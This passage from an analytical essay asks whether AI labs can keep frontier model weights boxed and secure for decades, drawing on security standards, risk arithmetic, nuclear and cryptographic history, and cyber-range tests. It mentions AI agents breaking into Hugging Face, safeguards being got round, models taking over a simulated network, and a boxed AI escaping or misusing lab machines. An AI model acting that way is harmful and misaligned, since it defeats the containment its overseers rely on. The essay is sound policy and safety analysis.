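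The other three options they examine set a common standard. They drew on seven existing sets of security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical factories and payment cards. The table simplifies their ratings.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards required by law | High | High | High |
| Standards for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
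| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary help from government | Low | Low | Low |

Industry certification works for payment cards because few shops can do without accepting them. An AI lab that refused certification might lose some reputation, but it could still sell its model. Government contracts offer a more definite reward, but a lab that earns little from them could give them up. More labs would do so as the standard got stricter, so contracts are a weak way to get a company to SL5.

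A legal minimum for security would apply to every developer of high-risk models. In the version Mitch and colleagues outline, inspectors would visit the labs, government hackers would try to break in, and a company that failed could be fined or have to suspend operations. If inspectors caught half of the labs that skimped on security, a fine would have to exceed 4 points to make strong security the better choice, though the fine matters less if regulators can shut a lab down.

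Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could favour rich companies over small ones and slow US labs while Chinese labs carry on as before. The formula for a shrinking lead gives a rough estimate of the slowdown's effect on the US lead. A six-month lead would last five years if a law slowed every US lab by 10 percent, but only one year if it slowed them by 50 percent. But having no law doesn't preserve the lead either if China can steal the best model. A legal minimum for security would therefore work best alongside research into security measures that slow labs down less.

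### What the law required by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to set a minimum level of protection for the weights of privately developed models. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for companies to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that this left unclear which models the framework covered, and he calls the resulting system licensing in practice.

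The Commerce Department also used export controls that June to require Anthropic to get licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. This shows that the government can restrict a model quickly, but limiting who may receive a model is different from setting how well a lab must guard it.

Congress has considered going further. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill, to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could cover unauthorised actions as well as theft. A Senate bill from October would make the defence secretary set reporting requirements and issue voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan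 Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The government would learn more about its suppliers, but they could still skimp on security because the guidance would be voluntary.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The law lets each company choose its level of protection, but it makes the labs' plans easier to compare, and a lab that breaks its published promises risks a penalty. Rivals trying to hold each other to strong security would still need audits to find out whether the measures worked.

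## Whether protection can last for decades

A law could push a lab to SL5, but the lab would then have to stay there through the 2030s and 2040s as its staff, chips and attackers changed. Premise 5 is that the lab could do this. Even a small yearly risk of failure becomes a large one over that time.

### How small risks add up

One commenter in an online discussion of AI security defined security strong enough to stop a state as an 80 to 90 percent chance that China would fail to steal a lab's weights over two years if the theft were one of its top three hacking priorities. They thought this roughly matched SL5. If those odds held for every two-year period, the lab would have only an 11 to 35 percent chance of keeping its weights for twenty years.

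Another commenter, who used to work in formal security, replied that nobody could protect a file in regular use that well even for two years. In their experience, organisations that heard what strong protection required usually refused, installed something much weaker and pretended it was equivalent.

If each lab has a yearly chance p of losing its weights, the chance that n labs all keep theirs for t years is (1 − p)^(n × t). The table shows the results for twenty years.

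| Yearly chance of a loss at each lab | One lab has no loss in 20 years | Five labs have no loss in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |

The first commenter's estimate implies a yearly risk of about 5 to 11 percent, near the bottom of the table. For five labs to have a 90 percent chance of all going twenty years without a loss, each would need to keep its yearly risk to about 0.1 percent. Labs could not confirm a figure that low from experience. A lab with a yearly risk of 5 percent would have a 60 percent chance of going its first ten years without a loss, and might then seem much safer than it was.

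The table uses the same risk for every year, but the real risk will almost certainly change. If it starts at 1 percent and grows by a fifth each year, one lab's chance of lasting twenty years is about 13 percent, compared with 82 percent if the risk stays at 1 percent. If it starts at 5 percent but shrinks by a fifth each year, the chance is about 78 percent, and it stays almost the same over a century because nearly all the danger comes early. Whether the risk rises or falls can therefore matter more than where it starts.

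The figures for five labs also assume independence, meaning that a theft from one lab doesn't make a theft from another more likely. But labs buy the same chips, rent from the same cloud companies and hire each other's staff. If the same flaws exposed all five labs, and nothing else did, the chance of no loss at any of them would be 82 percent, the same as for a single lab, but any loss would hit all five at once.

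Because nobody knows the true risk, a long run of success is more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose a lab's box is equally likely to be very good, with a 0.1 percent risk of failure each year, or poor, with a 10 percent risk. The average is about 5 percent, for which the table gives a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty years. The actual chance is 55 percent, because a very good box almost always lasts that long. This makes it important to know whether people have ever built protection that good.

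### Secrets that people kept

Brundage's main example of security that works is nuclear weapons, none of which has ever been stolen, as far as anyone knows. States have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years securing them, and he thinks anyone who wants a bomb would now do better to build one than to steal one. He also argues that bombs aren't easy to guard just because nobody uses them. Their keepers have to make them both secure and usable, because a bomb that isn't ready when its owner wants it won't deter anyone.

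He admits there was a close call when the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States helped Russia lock up its weapons. An AI box that has to last for decades may also have to stay secure if the organization that owns it collapses.

Warheads are easier to protect than a model's weights in one important way, because guards can detect a theft by counting them. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing.

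Nuclear material is harder to count and has been protected less successfully. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough for the plant to mistake for ordinary waste. The police caught him by chance when they arrested his neighbours for another theft. An AI lab that constantly sends out answers has a similar problem, since a small theft can look like normal traffic.

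The root keys of internet cryptography are closer to model weights because they are also data. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, use these keys to sign digital certificates. Brundage points out that billions of people depend on the keys and that a stolen one could be worth billions of dollars, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

Root keys are tiny, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect them. Their owners keep them in hardware designed never to reveal them, require several people to be present when anyone uses one, and use them rarely. A root key mostly signs other keys, which the owner uses daily and can replace. A model that answers questions all day is more like one of those daily keys.

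An attacker can also abuse a key without stealing it. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its machines to sign hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. The intruder didn't need a copy of the keys to do this. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. AI boxing has the same weakness if an intruder, or the AI itself, can use a model without removing it from the lab's machines.

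### Secrets that people lost

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had fences, guards and censored mail, and most of its workers didn't know what they were making. The physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of that design, in 1949. Fuchs didn't confess until 1950.

The project could not keep the design from Fuchs because he was helping to create it, and he could memorise it. His case is strong evidence that labs will struggle to keep their methods secret for decades, but weaker evidence that they will struggle to protect model weights, which nobody can memorise.

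Stuxnet is the best-known case of software crossing an air gap. It probably travelled on portable drives that people plugged into computers at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

Stuxnet's makers mainly had to get a small program into Natanz. Someone stealing a model's weights has to get a very large file out, so an air gap protects better against theft than it protected Iran against sabotage. But Stuxnet also spread to computers in many other countries, which its makers presumably didn't intend, and this led to its discovery. A program that copies itself can get past an air gap if people keep carrying drives across it, although Stuxnet was far smaller than a leading model.

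The US government suffered two other losses despite its size. Brundage mentions that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the Office of Personnel Management. Labs that vet their staff more closely will hold similar files, which could help a spy choose whom to approach. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a huge number of secret documents and flew to Hong Kong with them. The agency then introduced a two-person rule for administrators. The SL5 draft includes such a rule, along with controls on portable drives, so a lab that followed the draft would be harder to steal from in this way.

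A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in 2016. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Other attackers used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and in NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage, according to RAND. The tools were small, and the agency had to run them on other people's machines to use them. A lab that lets its agents work on customers' machines doesn't expose the weights in the same way, but like the NSA, it can't recall what it has lost once the weights get out.

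These cases suggest that people can keep something secret for decades if they use it in few places, let few people handle it and never have to explain it to anyone. Model weights in a small enclave fit that description fairly well. But the record probably overstates how often secrets were kept, because historians can only count the losses that somebody discovered.

### The nuclear comparison

Another forum commenter, who had earlier doubted boxing, said it could work as a local, one-time solution but not for "millions AIs and decades". They then gave a counterexample to their own view, saying that people have boxed nuclear bombs and power stations well enough to prevent large-scale catastrophe for around 70 years. They counted Chernobyl's distance from large cities as a form of boxing because it limited the harm when the reactor exploded in 1986.

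The counterexample is a good answer to the doubt that protection can last for decades, but not to the doubt that it can hold across millions of systems. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one for every 10,000 reactor-years. If a million boxed AI systems failed at the same rate, there would be about 100 such accidents a year.

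It is also harder to keep an AI at a distance. A power station can be built 100 kilometres from a city, but a model with an internet connection can reach other connected computers wherever they are. Reactor engineers have also had 70 years to learn from accidents while the physics stayed the same, whereas a lab puts a different and more capable system in its box every few months.

### AI as an attacker

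AISI tested how quickly attackers are improving. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the fictional company did sensitive commercial research and kept its research systems separate from its office systems. The AI models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take administrative control of the research systems.

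GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and a fault unrelated to the model cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed theories about how the defences worked, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks. It spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

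The models had some advantages that a real intruder would not:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders.
- One of Windows' main protections for passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

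The network was also smaller than most real ones, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the models, more money or a human helper could improve it.

The test shows that AI can make skilled hacking cheaper, but not that either model could steal weights from an SL5 enclave, where it would face an air gap, guards and a physical limit on outgoing data. RAND's weakest grade of attacker has up to $1,000 and a few days, and a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra fits within both limits. An intelligence agency with $10 million for one operation could pay for nearly 60,000 such runs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one model continued a break-in that a different model had started,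 which saved time and money. A lab that only partly repairs the damage after a break-in may therefore make the next one cheaper.

Current models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest, "Elite" group. An SL5 box should be at least as hard to break as those challenges, but if it has to last until 2046, it will also have to withstand the models developed by then.

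### Flaws that were always there

A box can also fail because its builders trusted something that was never secure. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their systems to those standards, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

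The SL5 draft relies on cryptography to protect portable drives, signed code and links between sites. If a spy could forge the lab's signature, an enclave would accept the spy's program as the lab's own. The lab can replace a broken algorithm, but a state that has already copied an encrypted file could store it for years and read it once it finds a way to break the encryption.

These discoveries also make a constant yearly risk less plausible. Before the labs found the weaknesses, anyone estimating the risk from past experience would have left them out.

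More surprises of this kind seem likely. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) uses code-breaking to show how AI changes the cost of research. Six experts might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising new idea for breaking a code. An AI system could generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Using AI makes sense even if each attempt has a tiny chance of success, as long as the answers are cheap to check.

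An attacker who owns the same chips and software as the lab can often privately test thousands of ways to break into the box, then use only the one that works. This is a good reason for RAND's strict SL5 rules on suppliers, since attackers can't practise on the lab's devices if they can't buy them.

Generous and colleagues wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory and were mainly worried about weapons systems. The US Navy plans to use its new Columbia-class submarines until late this century, a plan that depends on assumptions about how quickly other countries' science will advance. AI has already proved forecasts like that wrong. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have matched the AI system AlphaFold's accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures until the 2070s. A lab that designed a box to last thirty years would have to make a similar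 guess about what its attackers will be able to do.

### What defenders can do about it

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. In a two-week exercise, AISI used leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its research platform, and its staff fixed several real problems.

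For now, attackers may be getting more out of AI than defenders. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that a company has to worry about an agent shutting down its email by mistake, while a criminal can let an agent try anything.

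*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks by late November. But the attackers were using cheap models and weaknesses defenders already knew about, so a lab with good basic security would have little to fear from them. The attacks that matter for premise 5 are those nobody has seen before.

Patching helps in the long run only if defenders remove flaws faster than they add new ones. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that much of the internet uses to encrypt connections. At that rate, about 47 would be reported over the twenty years that a box relied on it. If defenders only fixed a program's flaws and added nothing new, they should eventually remove them all, but a lab that buys new chips every few years also has to install new software to run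 them, which can add new flaws.

A more lasting solution is to prove that the software has no flaws of a certain kind. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Doing the same for the millions of lines in a normal data centre would have taken too much work to be practical. AI should make such proofs much less work, and it can rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common mistakes. RAND already includes formal verification of key hardware among its SL5 measures.

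A proof covers only what someone thought to specify. A system's builders may prove that no program can read another's files and still overlook a covert channel. The proof also assumes that the chip behaves as its designers intended. A lab that asks its boxed AI to write the proofs has to trust that AI's judgment about what to specify.

Physical limits on outgoing data are the protection least vulnerable to hidden flaws, and a lab can go years without changing the device that enforces them. The main danger over decades is that the lab will replace the device with one that lets data out faster.

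The yearly risk could therefore fall for a small enclave with a few simple parts, as engineers repair what little software it has or prove it correct. The risk seems more likely to rise for a large company network with thousands of programs and agents, at least until defenders can use AI as freely as attackers do.

### When others can build the same model

Even if a lab's box works perfectly, other developers will be able to train equally capable models in a few years, and the box won't contain those models.

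In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, work that cost $1 million in 2026 would cost about $455 in 2029.

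Those are the costs of running a model. Training costs have fallen more slowly. But if the computing power needed for training keeps halving every eight months, a model that cost $5 billion to train in 2026 would cost about $220 million in 2029 and $10 million in 2032, even if chips got no cheaper. Only a few companies and governments could pay $5 billion, but thousands of companies could pay $10 million.

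Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability but cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jump by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has since come close to matching it.

Open models can also be cheap to run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These costs apply whether or not the attack succeeds, so the cheapest model isn't necessarily the best value. But an attacker may not need the best model if they can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

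Generous and colleagues conclude that preventing access to what AI can offer "seems impossible at the moment", because open models are close behind and the United States can't control what other countries release. They want the government to use the "critical window" between the creation of a powerful AI and its spread to find out what others will soon be able to do with it.

Keeping AI boxed for decades would require every capable developer to do it, and the number of capable developers keeps growing. If each lab has a 1 percent risk of a loss each year, the chance of getting through a year without one is 95 percent with five labs and 61 percent with fifty. Both figures assume that every developer builds a box, and a developer that publishes its weights makes the others' boxes much less useful.

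A reasonable reply is that by the time a small company can train the equal of a 2026 model, defenders will have the models of 2032 and may have fixed most of the weaknesses the old model could attack. The old model would then be less dangerous than when it was new. This is convincing for hacking, because people can patch software. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body and vaccines take time to make and distribute.

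### A bridge of a few years

Boxing is much easier to defend as a temporary way to hold one dangerous model for two or three years while people prepare for others like it. If each lab has a yearly risk of 1 percent, five labs have an 86 percent chance of getting through three years without a loss. Even with the first commenter's odds, a single lab has a 72 to 85 percent chance.

Boxing an AI for a short period also takes less cooperation than boxing it for decades, because a lab that is ahead can hold back its model on its own, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But if the lab spends that time only on building a more capable model, it will end up with a system that is harder to box and no better way to box it.

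Labs could also box each new model until the world had adapted to it, then release it and box the next one. This is probably the most realistic way to continue boxing for decades. But a lab would always have a model in the box, so it would face the yearly risk for as long as the practice continued, and the figures for twenty years would apply again. Each failure might do less harm, since the world would lose only a few weeks of preparation if a model escaped shortly before its release.

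### A lasting settlement

A lasting settlement would have to stop anyone from running a dangerous AI outside a box for as long as such systems remained dangerous. The nearest precedent is again the control of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Generous and colleagues attribute the lower number to treaties and nonproliferation efforts, which even rival powers helped to maintain. Brundage says that states with good security for their own weapons have helped others improve theirs, because almost nobody benefits from a stolen bomb.

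Labs have reason to help each other secure their boxes if they believe an escaped AI would threaten everyone. They have less reason if they see a model mainly as a product, since they may then benefit from a competitor's loss.

The nuclear settlement has lasted partly because bomb material is hard to make. A country needs a large plant to enrich uranium, and neither the physics nor the amount of uranium a bomb needs has changed much since 1945. The closest equivalent for AI is a large data centre full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design and make. Inspectors could count the chips and check how their owners use them.

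The number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model today, and inspectors can find any data centre with more than 10,000. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, then in a little over two years a developer could train the same model in a data centre too small for inspectors to find. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites, or governments would have to limit the research that makes training more efficient. That research is done on ordinary computers, and people who know the results can pass them on from memory, as Klaus Fuchs did with atomic bomb research.
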